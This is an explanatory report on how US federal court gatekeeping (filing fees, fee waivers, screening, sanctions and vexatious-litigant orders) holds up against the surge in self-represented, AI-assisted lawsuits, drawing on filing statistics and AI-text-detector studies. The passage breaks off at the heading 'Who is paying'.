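# Can court gatekeeping withstand near-costless AI-generated litigation?

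## How courts limit what they must decide

Court gatekeeping is the rules and practices courts use to deter, reject, restrict or quickly dispose of filings that do not merit full consideration. In the United States, the main tools are filing fees, early review of new cases, penalties for misconduct in litigation, and orders restricting people who file abusively. Courts and legislatures built these tools when writing a lawsuit took legal training, a lot of time, or the money to hire someone who had both. Generative AI programs such as ChatGPT, which write text on request, have removed most of that burden.

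People who sue without a lawyer, called "pro se" litigants in American courts, probably have the most to gain from AI-generated litigation. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that their share of non-prisoner federal civil cases stayed near 11% for two decades, then rose to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. Whether gatekeeping can hold at higher volumes depends on when in a case each control applies and whose time it uses.

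### One complaint, from filing to ruling

Suppose a man's credit report lists someone else's debt. The credit bureau won't remove it, a bank turns him down for a mortgage, and he decides to sue the bureau without a lawyer. Federal law gives him a claim, so he can sue in a federal district court, which is a trial court. He first has to write a complaint that explains why a federal court has power over the dispute, what his legal theory is, and what happened. The judiciary publishes fill-in templates for several common types of case, but not for his.

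A plaintiff owes a filing fee of $405. One who cannot afford it can ask for a fee waiver ("in forma pauperis"), which allows filing without paying first. *Proceedings in forma pauperis*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires a sworn statement of what the plaintiff owns, that they cannot pay, what the case is about and that they believe they are entitled to a remedy.

The clerk's office then opens a docket, the running record of the case, and assigns the case to a judge. This assignment is the simplest form of triage, the sorting of cases so that each gets a suitable amount of attention. Many cases go partly or wholly to a magistrate judge, a judicial officer who works under the district judges. Magistrate judges handle most pretrial work, but they can decide a whole civil case only if both sides consent. Without that consent, a magistrate judge considering a motion that would end the case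 writes a report recommending a ruling, which a district judge accepts or rejects. Magistrate judges issued 43,740 such reports in fiscal 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts—Reports and Recommendations Issued by U.S. Magistrate Judges* (2025).

If the man asked for a fee waiver, the court next screens his complaint on its own initiative, often before the credit bureau has to answer. The U.S. Code requires the court to dismiss the case "at any time" if his claim of poverty is untrue, if the case is frivolous or malicious, if it fails to state a claim, or if it seeks money from a defendant who is legally immune. A frivolous case has no arguable basis in law or fact. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Neitzke v. Williams* (1989) that a case can fail to state a claim without being frivolous. If the man alleged that the bureau controls his thoughts by radio, his case would be frivolous.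 If he alleged only that its staff were rude to him, it would fail to state a claim, because the law offers no remedy for rudeness. At the time of *Neitzke*, the statute let courts dismiss a case only if it was frivolous or malicious or the claim of poverty was untrue. In 1996 Congress added failure to state a claim and changed "may dismiss" to "shall dismiss". It also told courts to screen prisoners' suits against government bodies and officials before docketing them, where feasible.

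If the complaint survives, the bureau's lawyers can file a motion to dismiss, arguing that the facts he alleges, even if true, give him no right to a remedy. He writes a response, they reply, and a judge rules. If he doesn't respond, he may lose by default.

A judge can impose sanctions at any point in a case. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, certifies that it is based on a reasonable inquiry. If the man's response cites a case that does not exist, the judge can sanction him only after someone has looked up the citation. The judge can then fine him, make him pay some of the bureau's legal fees or, if the violation is serious enough, dismiss the suit.

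If he loses and keeps suing the bureau, the court can issue a vexatious-litigant order, which bars a named person from filing at all or from filing without permission. Congress wrote a similar general rule for prisoners. After three dismissals for frivolousness, malice or failure to state a claim, a prisoner loses the fee waiver unless in imminent danger of serious physical injury.

State courts handle over 90% of American civil litigation. Most charge less than federal courts and require less of a complaint, which only has to make clear to the other side what the dispute is about. In England and Wales, court fees for money claims rise with the sum claimed, and the loser ordinarily pays much of the winner's legal costs, so the cost of bringing a weak case depends more on the outcome than it does in the United States.

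### Why the court has to read it

In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about five times its usual number of submissions, many of them machine-written, and temporarily stopped accepting new stories. Shah and Levy open their study with the episode because a federal trial court can't do the same. Unlike the Supreme Court, district courts mostly don't choose their cases. Congress defines by statute which disputes the federal courts may hear, and a litigant whose case falls within the definition gets a ruling of some kind.

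The court also cannot read the man's complaint as strictly as it would read a law firm's. That rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Haines v. Kerner* (1972). Officials had put an Illinois inmate in solitary confinement after he hit another prisoner with a shovel. He sued, alleging that they had denied him due process and that sleeping on a cell floor with only blankets had aggravated an old foot injury and a circulatory ailment. The trial court dismissed the suit before he could offer evidence, and the appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed in a short unsigned opinion. It held self-represented complaints to "less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers", and found that the inmate's allegations, "however inartfully pleaded", entitled him to a chance to offer evidence. It took no view on whether he was right. In *Hughes v. Rowe* (1980), the Supreme Court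 called this settled law.

Under *Haines* (1972), a complaint survived unless it was beyond doubt that the plaintiff could prove "no set of facts" that would entitle him to relief. The Court replaced that part of the test in *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009), when it began to require facts that make the claim plausible. The law professor Arbel traces this change in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (2025). The generous reading that *Haines* required still applies, so judges have the awkward job of demanding plausible facts while making allowances for how badly someone has set them out.

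Making allowances for self-represented litigants takes time. When a lawyer's complaint leaves out something essential, a judge can fairly hold the lawyer to the complaint as written. But when a litigant has no lawyer, a law clerk has to work out whether the facts, put in a better order, would support a claim that the litigant described badly. Shah and Levy count this among the reasons that self-represented cases get a disproportionate share of judicial attention.

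### Why there are only so many judges

District courts had 678 authorized judgeships in 2005 and 677 in fiscal 2025. Over the same years, civil filings rose from 253,273 to 303,563, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts—Civil Cases Filed, Terminated, and Pending*. New civil cases per judgeship therefore rose by a fifth, from about 374 to 448.

Only Congress can create federal judgeships, and it rarely does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authorization of New U.S. Circuit and District Court Judgeships*, it has authorized 28 new district judgeships since the last comprehensive law in 1990, and none since 2003. The findings in the U.S. Congress' *JUDGES Act*, a bill to add more, describe this as the longest such gap since 1789. An earlier version, which would have added 66 district judgeships over ten years, passed both chambers in 2024, but President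 Biden vetoed it that December. Members reintroduced it in the House in 2025. Meanwhile, the Judicial Conference, the federal judges' policy-making body, asked for 69 judgeships, according to U.S. Courts' *The Courts and Congress*. In May 2026, a senator was still working on a possible revised bill and there had been no movement in the House, according to the Federal Bar Association's *Government Relations Update* (2026). Filling vacancies would not help much either, since only 34 of 890 federal judicial positions were vacant.

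Judicial capacity is not entirely fixed, though. Between 1990 and 2024, the number of senior judges, who are semi-retired but still take cases, doubled from 201 to 407, and the number of full-time magistrate judges rose from 329 to 563, according to U.S. Courts. The Judicial Conference authorizes magistrate positions itself, as the Federal Judicial Center explains, so their number can grow without a new judgeship law, though Congress still has to fund the salaries. In fiscal 2025, senior judges closed 62,287 cases and magistrate judges closed 17,364 with the parties' consent, according to U.S. Courts. This capacity was added over decades, while self-represented filings took about three years to rise above their old range.

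### Drafting as an unwritten control

The difficulty of writing a complaint perhaps did more than any formal control to limit what courts had to decide, though no rule lists it as a control. A person who cannot produce a complaint cannot file a case.

In Shah and Levy's small model of the decision to file, *Y(e)* is the payoff a person expects after putting effort *e* into the case, and *c(e)* is the burden of that effort in time, stress and lost pay. The person chooses the effort that makes *Y(e) − c(e)* as large as possible. They file on their own if the result is at least zero, unless hiring a lawyer would leave them better off. AI lowers *c(e)* and raises what each hour of effort produces. The new self-represented filers are therefore people who used to fall just short of filing, plus some who would once have paid a lawyer.

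No part of that calculation measures legal merit alone. The expected payoff combines the chance of winning with the money at stake, so a near-certain claim for a few hundred dollars goes unfiled while a long shot at a large sum may be filed. The burden of suing, the other part of the calculation, depends on schooling, free time and fluency in English, which have little to do with who is in the right.

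Many claims are dropped earlier than this. Arbel draws on a model from legal sociology, "naming, blaming, claiming", in which a person must recognize an injury, attribute it to someone, and then see it as grounds for a legal demand. Most grievances drop out at these stages, poorer people's more often. Arbel told ChatGPT that a landlord wanted the tenant to pay for mold in the basement. ChatGPT replied that landlords are usually responsible for keeping a home habitable. A lawyer would find that unremarkable, but it took the tenant through all three stages at once.

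The same barriers kept out plenty of bad litigation. Professional debt buyers, who buy unpaid accounts in bulk and sue to collect on them, generally don't pursue debts under $500, and often not under $1,000, because suing costs too much. Arbel does not conclude that the barriers did more good than harm, since they also shut out important cases and probably fall hardest on the poor.

The effort of filing gave courts information. Arbel compares the plausibility standard to "proof of work", the computing puzzle that some blockchain networks make participants solve before trusting them. Someone who spends days on a detailed complaint probably believes in the case, because the later costs of litigation only make sense for a person who expects to gain from it. A judge could also spot a low-effort filing quickly. An AI model turns a vague grievance into orderly paragraphs with headings and citations,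 and it may invent facts. The complaint then looks carefully prepared even though it took hardly any effort, and checking it takes longer than before. Courts have therefore lost a quick signal of whether a filer believes in the case, but the same tool has given a way in to people whom the old barrier wrongly kept out.

### A way to test each control

The burden on a court can be put as a product:

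**Load = number of cases × docket entries per case × staff time per entry**

A docket entry is one recorded event, such as a motion, a response or an order. Staff time includes the time of everyone from the clerk's office to the judge. The number of cases can be a misleading measure of workload, because a judge can manage mass litigation in bulk with common orders. In fiscal 2020, a single Florida district recorded about 196,000 self-represented filings from mass litigation, more than 1,400 times its normal level. Docket entries are also a rough measure, since a scheduling notice takes minutes and a ruling on a motion to dismiss can take days, but they reflect the activity within each case. Shah and Levy found that the average number of entries in the first 180 days of a self-represented case rose from 16.9 before capable AI arrived to 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025.

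All the numbers in this example are assumed. If a district gets 500 self-represented cases a year, with 17 entries per case and half an hour of staff time per entry, its staff spend 4,250 hours on them. If cases rise by half to 750, and entries per case rise to 23, the work roughly doubles to 8,625 hours.

Suppose that 150 of the 750 cases are hopeless. Each would take 11.5 hours if it ran its course, or 1,725 hours for the lot. What a control saves out of that total depends on the answers to three questions:

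- Does it act before or after someone at the court has read the filing?
- Does it work on one filing, or on a person's future filings?
- Who bears the cost of each further filing?

A fee that deterred only those 150 people would save all 1,725 hours, because the court would have nothing to review. (Real fees deter whoever is short of money.) Screening requires the court to review all 750 complaints to find the 150. At two extra hours per complaint, that takes 1,500 hours and leaves a net saving of 225. Screening saves the court time only if the extra review takes less than 2.3 hours per complaint, which is the share of cases removed (0.2) times the hours each would have taken (11.5). If longer and more polished complaints push the review to three hours, screening takes 525 more hours than it saves, although it still spares 150 defendants the expense of answering.

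Whether vexatious-litigant orders save a court time depends on how many people sent the 150 filings. If ten people filed 15 each, and each order takes 20 hours to prepare, the court spends 200 hours once and could save most of the 1,725 hours in each later year. If 150 people filed once each, orders against them would save no time.

AI has most changed the burden of each additional filing. That burden used to fall on the filer as well as on everyone else, but now the filer spends minutes while the court and the defendant still spend hours. The table applies the questions to each control in its ordinary federal form.

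| Control | Before or after reading | One filing or future filings | Who bears the cost of a further filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing fee | Before | One filing | The filer, unless the court waives the fee |
| Assignment to a magistrate judge | Mostly before | One filing | The court, with less of a district judge's time |
| Screening | After | One filing | The court |
| Motion to dismiss | After | One filing | The defendant, then the court |
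| Sanction | After | One filing, plus any deterrent effect | The court and the opponent first; the filer if the penalty sticks |
| Vexatious-litigant order | After, for the filings that led to it; later ones get a shorter check | A person's future filings | The filer, who must ask permission, and the court, which must rule on the request |

Only the filing fee makes the filer pay before the court does any work on the merits, and a fee waiver removes that requirement.

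## How much AI has added to court filings

Federal district courts received 41,490 self-represented civil cases in fiscal 2025, excluding prisoners' cases, up from an average of 23,210 a year from fiscal 2005 to 2022. AI almost certainly accounts for part of the increase, but it is hard to say how much because case records don't show which litigants used a chatbot. Researchers have had to infer AI's effect from when and where filings rose and whether the complaints read like AI-generated text.

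### Counting the cases

Both figures come from Shah and Levy, who studied more than 4.5 million non-prisoner federal cases filed since fiscal 2005. They used an annual table from the courts' administrative office and a case-by-case database from the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency. They left out organized mass litigation and cases filed by prisoners, who face different rules and incentives.

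In the annual table, the self-represented share of filings was 11.6% in fiscal 2022, 11.4% in 2023, 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. Federal fiscal 2023 began in October 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share is higher in the database, at 14.1% in 2022 and 19.9% in 2025, but in both sources it rose by between five and six percentage points over the period.

Nearly all of the rise comes from plaintiffs without lawyers. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer averaged 19,705 a year from fiscal 2015 to 2022 and reached 39,167 in fiscal 2025. Cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Plaintiffs choose to be in court, so whatever changed must have affected people's willingness or ability to sue.

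All but six states had more self-represented cases in fiscal 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022, so a local explanation for the increase, such as one court opening a help desk, is very unlikely.

Vermont is the extreme case. Its federal court used to get about 45 self-represented cases a year, and in fiscal 2024 it got 1,121. Nearly all the new cases came from immigrants with real grievances. Their applications had been stuck for months or years, and they wanted a judge to order the immigration agency to decide them. Applicants had been sharing instructions online for suing in Vermont, a small court with a fast docket. One Reddit user who wrote a guide had asked Microsoft Copilot to draft the petition, then recommended paying a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr $150 to polish it. Vermont shows how AI can produce a surge in filings, but excluding it would lower the national self-represented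 share by less than half a percentage point.

Civil filings as a whole grew much less. Shah and Levy put the total for fiscal 2025 about 31,170 cases above the pre-AI average, a rise of 14.4%. Self-represented cases made up 18,280 of the additional cases, or 59%. The other 12,900 or so had lawyers on both sides. Shah and Levy call represented filings "essentially constant", which is fair over the long run, but these figures still put them nearly 7% above the pre-AI average.

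### Which cases AI should affect most

Shah and Levy's model of the decision to file also predicts where self-representation should grow. Let *V* be what a lawyer is worth to a person with a claim, meaning the better result a lawyer would get plus the effort a lawyer would save. The person hires one if *V* is at least as large as the price, *p*. AI makes it easier to go alone, so it lowers *V* by some amount, *a*. For a given type of case, this gives:

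**Change in self-represented share ≈ a × f(p)**

Here *f(p)* measures how many people are close to the point where a lawyer is only just worth the price. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and is worth $5,800 to a woman with a wage claim. If AI reduces that value by $1,000, she is better off representing herself. The same reduction wouldn't change whether a company defending a patent worth millions hires a lawyer. AI should therefore raise self-representation most in case types where many people were already close to doing without a lawyer.

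The formula, taken literally, covers only people who would have sued with a lawyer and now sue without one. If they were the main source of the new cases, filings by people with lawyers should have dropped, but by Shah and Levy's count they did not. The formula leaves out people who would not otherwise have sued, who are probably most of the new plaintiffs. It is therefore more useful as a reason to expect uneven growth than as a way to calculate it.

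To test the prediction, Shah and Levy ranked 86 types of case by how often people represented themselves before AI, then split the list into two groups with about the same number of cases in each. They call the group with more self-representation "simple". It includes civil rights (51% self-represented before AI), foreclosure (31%) and employment discrimination (18%). The "complex" group includes patents (3%), product liability (4%) and insurance (5%). The labels are loose, because the split is based on rates of self-representation and not on how hard the law is, but the paperwork does differ. Original complaints for which the courts publish a fill-in form make up 63% of the simple group and none of the complex group. (Social Security cases, which are in the complex group, have their own form, but Shah and Levy class them as reviews of an agency's decision.) After 2022 the self-represented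 share rose sharply in the simple group and hardly moved in the complex group. Moving the dividing line up or down the list gave similar results.

### What the 158% figure measures

Shah and Levy's most alarming finding is that, in the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. The figure covers the 54 of 94 federal districts that publish complete docket feeds.

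A 158% rise means the volume was 2.58 times its old level. Entries per case rose from 16.9 to 23.3, or 1.38 times. Dividing 2.58 by 1.38 gives 1.87, so the number of cases per court rose by about 87%, and the rest of the increase came from more entries per case. The 158% rise is also the highest in the series, and the average since late 2022 was 64%.

Entries per represented case rose too, from 18.2 to 22.5. Because there are so many more represented cases, they contribute more to the total than you would expect from the 158% figure. The table shows Shah and Levy's case counts multiplied by their entries per case.

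| | Cases per year before AI | Cases in fiscal 2025 | Entries per case before AI | Entries per case, mid-2025 | Implied entries before AI | Implied entries, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-represented | 23,210 | 41,490 | 16.9 | 23.3 | 0.39 million | 0.97 million |
| Represented | about 193,200 | about 206,100 | 18.2 | 22.5 | 3.52 million | 4.64 million |
| All | about 216,500 | about 247,600 | | | 3.91 million | 5.60 million |

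This calculation is rough because it applies entry counts from 54 districts to the whole country, and the "before AI" averages cover different years. But it suggests that early docket activity rose by roughly 43% overall, and that about two-thirds of the extra entries were in cases where everyone had a lawyer. Shah and Levy think these cases may have become busier because lawyers use AI too. A court that worries only about self-represented litigants would miss most of the extra entries, although an entry in a self-represented case may well take longer to deal with.

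The same division weakens the contrast between simple and complex cases. In the simple types, self-represented entries per court rose from 802 to 2,234 a quarter, and entries per case from 16.4 to 24.3. That works out to about 49 cases per court before AI and 92 after, or 1.88 times as many. In the complex types, entries per court rose from 227 to 413 while entries per case stayed at about 19. That is 12 cases before and 22 after, or 1.80 times as many. So the number of cases grew almost equally fast in both groups. The simple types supplied about four-fifths of the extra cases, but they were already about four-fifths of self-represented cases. (Vermont's immigration petitions fall in the complex group, and may explain some of its growth.)

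The groups differ mainly in activity per case, which rose by 48% in simple cases and hardly at all in complex ones. This fits the idea that AI helps most where the work consists of writing documents. The growth in case numbers would look much the same if something unrelated to AI had made people everywhere more willing to sue without a lawyer.

### A steeper trend, with no sudden jump

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) tested the timing more formally, using about 2.8 million federal filings from fiscal 2008 to 2025. Self-represented plaintiffs accounted for an average of 11.3% of filings before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and 16.9% after it.

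Comparing two averages can mislead if the share was already rising, so Cohen-Sasson used an interrupted time series. This method fits a trend line to the quarters before a cutoff, then tests whether the level jumped immediately afterwards and whether the slope changed. The estimated jump was 1.1 percentage points, small enough to be chance. But the share's growth increased from less than 0.1 points a year before the cutoff to about 3 points a year after it. By the end of fiscal 2025 the share was about eight points above the old trend, and in the last quarter it reached 22.3%.

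People take up new tools gradually, so AI should produce a steepening slope, but so could many other gradual social changes. Cohen-Sasson found that the result held after accounting for the pandemic, differences between districts and the mix of case types. Those checks can rule out, for example, a shift toward districts where self-representation was always common, but not another cause that began to push filings up nationwide at around the same time.

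The changes across types of case are mostly what one would expect from AI, with some exceptions. The share of self-represented plaintiffs rose from 28.2% to 35.6% in civil rights cases, and from 11.2% to 19.5% in "other statutory" cases, a mixed group of claims under particular federal laws. It stayed flat in intellectual property cases. But it fell by 2.3 points in Social Security cases, for which the courts publish a form, and by 3.7 points in immigration cases, despite what happened in Vermont.

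Cohen-Sasson's figures also put a limit on how many people could have used a chatbot instead of a lawyer. After the cutoff, self-represented plaintiffs filed about 2,270 more cases per quarter, while represented plaintiffs filed about 1,020 fewer. Even if every missing represented case had become a self-represented one, those cases would account for less than half of the increase. The true number is probably much smaller, because both kinds of filing rose in civil rights, and in other statutory cases represented filings began falling before ChatGPT's release.

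### How text detectors work, and why legal prose is hard for them

Running text detectors on the complaints themselves is a more direct test. A typical detector is trained on examples of human and machine writing and gives each new document a score. The score measures only how closely the writing resembles those examples, because the detector has no information about how the text was produced. Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold above which a document counts as AI-written.

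The flagged share depends on the true share of AI-written documents (*s*), the fraction of those that the detector catches (*c*), and the fraction of human documents that it flags by mistake (*m*):

**Flagged share = s × c + (1 − s) × m**

If 300 of 1,000 complaints are AI-written, a strict threshold that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest marks 187 complaints, or 19%. A loose threshold that catches 95% and wrongly flags 20% marks 425, or 43%. The true share in this example is 30%, and correcting either estimate requires knowing *c* and *m* for that kind of document.

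Both rates are hard to know for legal documents. Lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and reuse standard passages, which gives a detector little evidence to use, and companies may not have trained their detectors on legal writing. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) ran one detector at different settings on the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California. Depending on the settings, it flagged from 10% to 98% of them, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*.

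Researchers can estimate the AI-written share of a collection of documents by finding the mixture of human and machine writing that best explains its text. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes an early use of this method, which estimated that between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences was AI-modified soon after ChatGPT's release. Such an estimate can be fairly good even when a verdict on any one document would be unreliable. The method is therefore useful for measuring a trend, but a judge can't use it to determine whether a particular complaint came from a chatbot.

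### How many complaints show signs of AI

Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on 1,600 federal complaints, 200 per year from 2019 to 2026. They chose it because, in a benchmark of four detectors, it was the only one to keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. They counted a complaint as AI-flagged if Pangram estimated a probability above zero that AI had written it.

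The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. It checked only 200 complaints a year, so the 2026 figure represents 36 documents, with a margin of error from about 13% to 24%, but the upward trend is clear.

The 18% comes from a sample that includes lawyers' complaints, but people commonly misread it as the share of self-represented complaints written with AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critical reply to the study, wrongly describes the 1,600 documents as filings by self-represented litigants. Lawyers' complaints are probably overrepresented in the sample, because Shah and Levy took the documents from a public archive of court records downloaded by people with a certain browser extension. Those people are mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers, so the archive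 has few self-represented cases. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, the share for all federal complaints is higher than 18%, and the share for self-represented complaints is higher still.

Georgetown Law is right to be wary of the detector, though. The benchmark did not include legal text. Other researchers have found that detectors disproportionately flag writing by people whose first language is not English, and that paraphrasing can hide AI text almost completely, reducing accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6% in one test. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which largely answers the worry about false positives, since those were real legal documents. But the sample probably includes few self-represented immigrants, so the result is less reassuring about them. Missed AI text is probably the larger problem. The Stanford researchers found that Pangram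 and another detector either failed on court filings or needed extensive tuning.

Cohen-Sasson avoided commercial detectors and studied only self-represented plaintiffs. The study used 12,842 of their complaints, from civil rights and other statutory cases, to build a score from three features of the writing, then set a threshold using complaints that predate ChatGPT. Some human-written complaints cross any such threshold, so the useful number is the increase over the old rate. Among complaints written without a court's fill-in form, the share above the threshold rose by 13.9 percentage points. Text pasted from a chatbot stands out much less among a form's printed headings and boxes.

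The Stanford study went further in calibrating its tools. The researchers needed legal documents that AI had definitely helped to write, so they used Damien Charlotin's database of cases where judges have criticized parties for citing fictitious authorities. A lawyer or litigant who cites a nonexistent case very likely got it from a chatbot. The researchers combined these filings, which numbered nearly 1,000 according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026), with a set of controls to make a benchmark called PhantomDocket. A second tool, ScoreMix, adjusts a detector's scores and estimates how many new filings look more like the ones with fake citations than like filings from before ChatGPT.

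By this measure, the share of Santa Clara complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from almost none in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that San Francisco's share was also above a third. Both figures exclude debt collection cases. Among self-represented litigants in Santa Clara, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, while for lawyers it was about a third.

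The method's reference group is people whose fake citations a judge noticed. They are probably among the more careless users of AI, and a careful person's edited draft may not look much like theirs. If so, the estimates are too low, and the researchers describe them as conservative.

The overall rate of AI use in Santa Clara's non-debt complaints is close to the rate for lawyers, so lawyers must file most of those complaints. They probably also file most of the AI-assisted ones, even though self-represented litigants are about twice as likely to use AI.

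The 72% figure also doesn't measure how many lawsuits AI has caused. It could have arisen without any extra cases if people who were going to sue anyway switched from library books and search engines to a chatbot. Dan Ho, a law professor and co-author of the study, told Focal News that many self-represented litigants are making that switch.

### Whether AI caused the rise

For most of their study, Shah and Levy are careful about causation. Everyone with an internet connection got access to each new model at the same time, so there are no courts or litigants without AI to compare with. They say they have found a break in a long, stable series that is hard to explain unless AI played some part, but have not identified a causal effect. In their conclusion they are less careful and call the increase "technology-driven". Georgetown Law objects that the data can't support that claim, and offers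 two other explanations.

The first is debt. American households owed $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, including $1.28 trillion on credit cards. People who fall behind get sued, and they can't afford lawyers. But this would produce more self-represented defendants, and the federal courts saw fewer of them. Hardship could still create plaintiffs, such as homeowners who sue to stop a foreclosure. Better evidence for this explanation comes from the years after the financial crisis. By Georgetown Law's reading of Shah and Levy's data, self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, and their share of the docket went from 10% to 14%. If that is right, self-represented filing was less stable before AI than Shah and Levy suggest, and its share can rise by several points without any new technology.

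An economic downturn might also explain why the growth was in "simple" cases. Georgetown Law points out that people in consumer and foreclosure disputes tend not to be well off, unlike people with patents or large stock holdings. A downturn would therefore increase filings first in the same kinds of case as chatbots would.

The second explanation is weaker federal enforcement. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation and lost 70% of its lawyers. People those agencies might once have helped may now be bringing their own lawsuits. A staff attorney at the federal court in Minnesota saw a 50% increase in non-prisoner filings starting around March 2025, two months after the change of administration.

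The self-represented share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% by the end of fiscal 2024, in September 2024, before enforcement weakened. So weaker enforcement can't have started the rise, but it may have added to it, because about 10,000 of the 18,280 extra cases arrived in fiscal 2025. AI models also improved a great deal that year, and nobody has separated the two effects.

Georgetown Law also notes that filings began to climb in 2021, well before ChatGPT, but most of the early climb looks like a recovery from the pandemic. In the Federal Judicial Center's database, the self-represented share fell from 14.1% in fiscal 2019 to 12.5% by 2021, then returned to 14.1% in 2022. It first exceeded its 2019 level in 2023, at 14.9%, and then rose to 17.1% and 19.9%.

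The increase in fiscal 2023 also makes it harder to attribute all the growth to AI. Self-represented litigants filed 27,370 cases that year, 18% above the old average, though their share in the annual table stayed flat because represented filings also rose. ChatGPT was available for ten of the twelve months, but Shah and Levy's detector flagged only two of 200 complaints from 2023, so AI probably had little to do with that year's increase. Using 27,370 as the baseline instead of the long-run average leaves about 14,100 extra cases in fiscal 2025 that AI might explain, a rise of 52% rather than 79%.

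Complaints flagged as AI-written can account for only part of the increase. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 6,423 cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release, up from 4,152 before, so the increase makes up about 35% of the later filings. Cohen-Sasson's net flagged share is 13.9%, less than half of that. The two figures don't cover the same set of cases, and a detector will miss someone who asked a chatbot whether they had a claim and then wrote the complaint in their own words.

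The best evidence for AI's role is probably the increase in filings per case. Debt and weak enforcement would both bring more people to court, but unlike a tool that writes a motion in a minute, neither gives a plaintiff an obvious reason to file more papers once there. Cohen-Sasson also found that complaints flagged as AI-generated cite far more legal authority than unflagged ones, which is unusual for people with no legal training. Together with the spread across nearly every state and the steady growth in AI-flagged text, this makes it likely that AI caused a good part of the federal rise since fiscal 2024, though no published study gives a defensible percentage.

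A large increase in immigration detention would also raise the count of self-represented cases, even if no detainee used a chatbot. Shah and Levy say they excluded prisoners' cases, but their list of simple case types still includes habeas petitions from immigration detainees, which ask a judge to rule on whether the detention is lawful. Before AI, detainees filed more than half of these petitions without a lawyer.

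### State courts and other countries

Federal courts handle only a small part of American litigation, and there is much less evidence from state courts. Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect there because filing is easier. That is plausible, but lower barriers could also mean that fewer people needed a tool like ChatGPT to file. Companies also file many state cases. Georgetown Law cites evidence that debt collectors already use AI to file in bulk, and a collector who sues thousands of people at once could add far more to a state docket than individuals writing their own complaints. The Stanford figures don't measure this because they leave out debt cases.

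Self-represented proceedings in the Federal Court of Australia rose from 477 to 861, an increase of about 80%, which is close to the 79% rise in the American federal count. The Australian figure doesn't show that AI was the cause, because it is only a count of proceedings, with no test of the documents for AI use and no comparison between types of case. The increase is small enough that a few hundred people with a common grievance could account for most of it, much as immigration applicants did in Vermont.

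## Filing fees and fee waivers

A person who files a federal lawsuit must pay the filing fee or request a waiver before the court considers the complaint. Congress sets the main part of the fee at $350, and the Judicial Conference can add to it, according to OpenJurist's *28 USC 1914*. The Judicial Conference's *Miscellaneous Fee Schedules* raised the added part from $55 to $61 on December 1, 2026, raising the total from $405 to $411. Many sources still give the old total. Fix the Court's *Judiciary Voted in March to Increase Filing Fees* (2026) reported that the fee would stay at $405, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana lists the new $61 charge but still gives the total as $405.

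The federal court filing fee rose from $250 to $350 in April 2006, according to Prison Legal News' *Federal Court Filing Fees Increased*. It has gone up by only $61 in the twenty years since, well below inflation.

The filing fee also covers the whole case, so a plaintiff who files forty motions pays the same as one who files none. U.S. Courts' *District Court Miscellaneous Fee Schedule* lists charges for copies, record searches and documents unrelated to a pending case, but none for a motion in an open case. By Shah and Levy's counts, self-represented cases now have more early docket entries, so a $405 fee worked out to about $24 per early entry before AI and $17 by mid-2025.

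Shah and Levy put the federal filing fee at about double the median state fee, which implies a state median of roughly $200. Only the largest states, such as California and Florida, charge as much as the federal courts. Arbel reports that fees in Colorado range from $31 to nearly $300.

### The test for a waiver

The U.S. Code sets no income limit for a fee waiver. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Adkins v. DuPont* (1948) that litigants qualify if they could not pay and still afford the necessities of life for themselves and their dependents, even if they are not destitute. Judges apply that standard to each litigant's sworn statement of finances, so two people with the same income can get different rulings.

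A plaintiff outside prison who gets a waiver pays neither part of the fee, and court officers deliver the lawsuit to the defendant for free. The court also reviews the complaint's merit early, which it doesn't do for most paying plaintiffs.

### The fee as a share of the price of suing

American lawyers charge an average of $292 an hour, and a common dispute costs between $2,754 and $6,370, according to Arbel. The table adds the federal filing fee to those costs and to the costs of two hypothetical people who value their time at $20 an hour. One spends 40 hours preparing a complaint alone, and the other spends two hours using a chatbot that costs $20 a month.

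| How the plaintiff prepares the case | Cost of preparation | Total with $411 fee | Fee as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, more expensive dispute | $6,370 | $6,781 | 6% |
| Lawyer, cheaper dispute | $2,754 | $3,165 | 13% |
| Alone, 40 hours | $800 | $1,211 | 34% |
| With a chatbot, two hours | $60 | $471 | 87% |

The lawyer's price covers more work than a complaint, so the comparison somewhat overstates how much a chatbot saves. Still, the filing fee used to be a small part of the cost of suing, and for a chatbot user it is now nearly all of it.

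The fee would have to rise to $1,151, nearly three times the current fee, to bring the chatbot user's total cost back up to that of the person who worked alone. It would have to rise to about $3,100 to match the cost of using the cheaper lawyer. Neither increase would affect someone with a fee waiver, whose cost has fallen from $800 to $60.

### Who is paying

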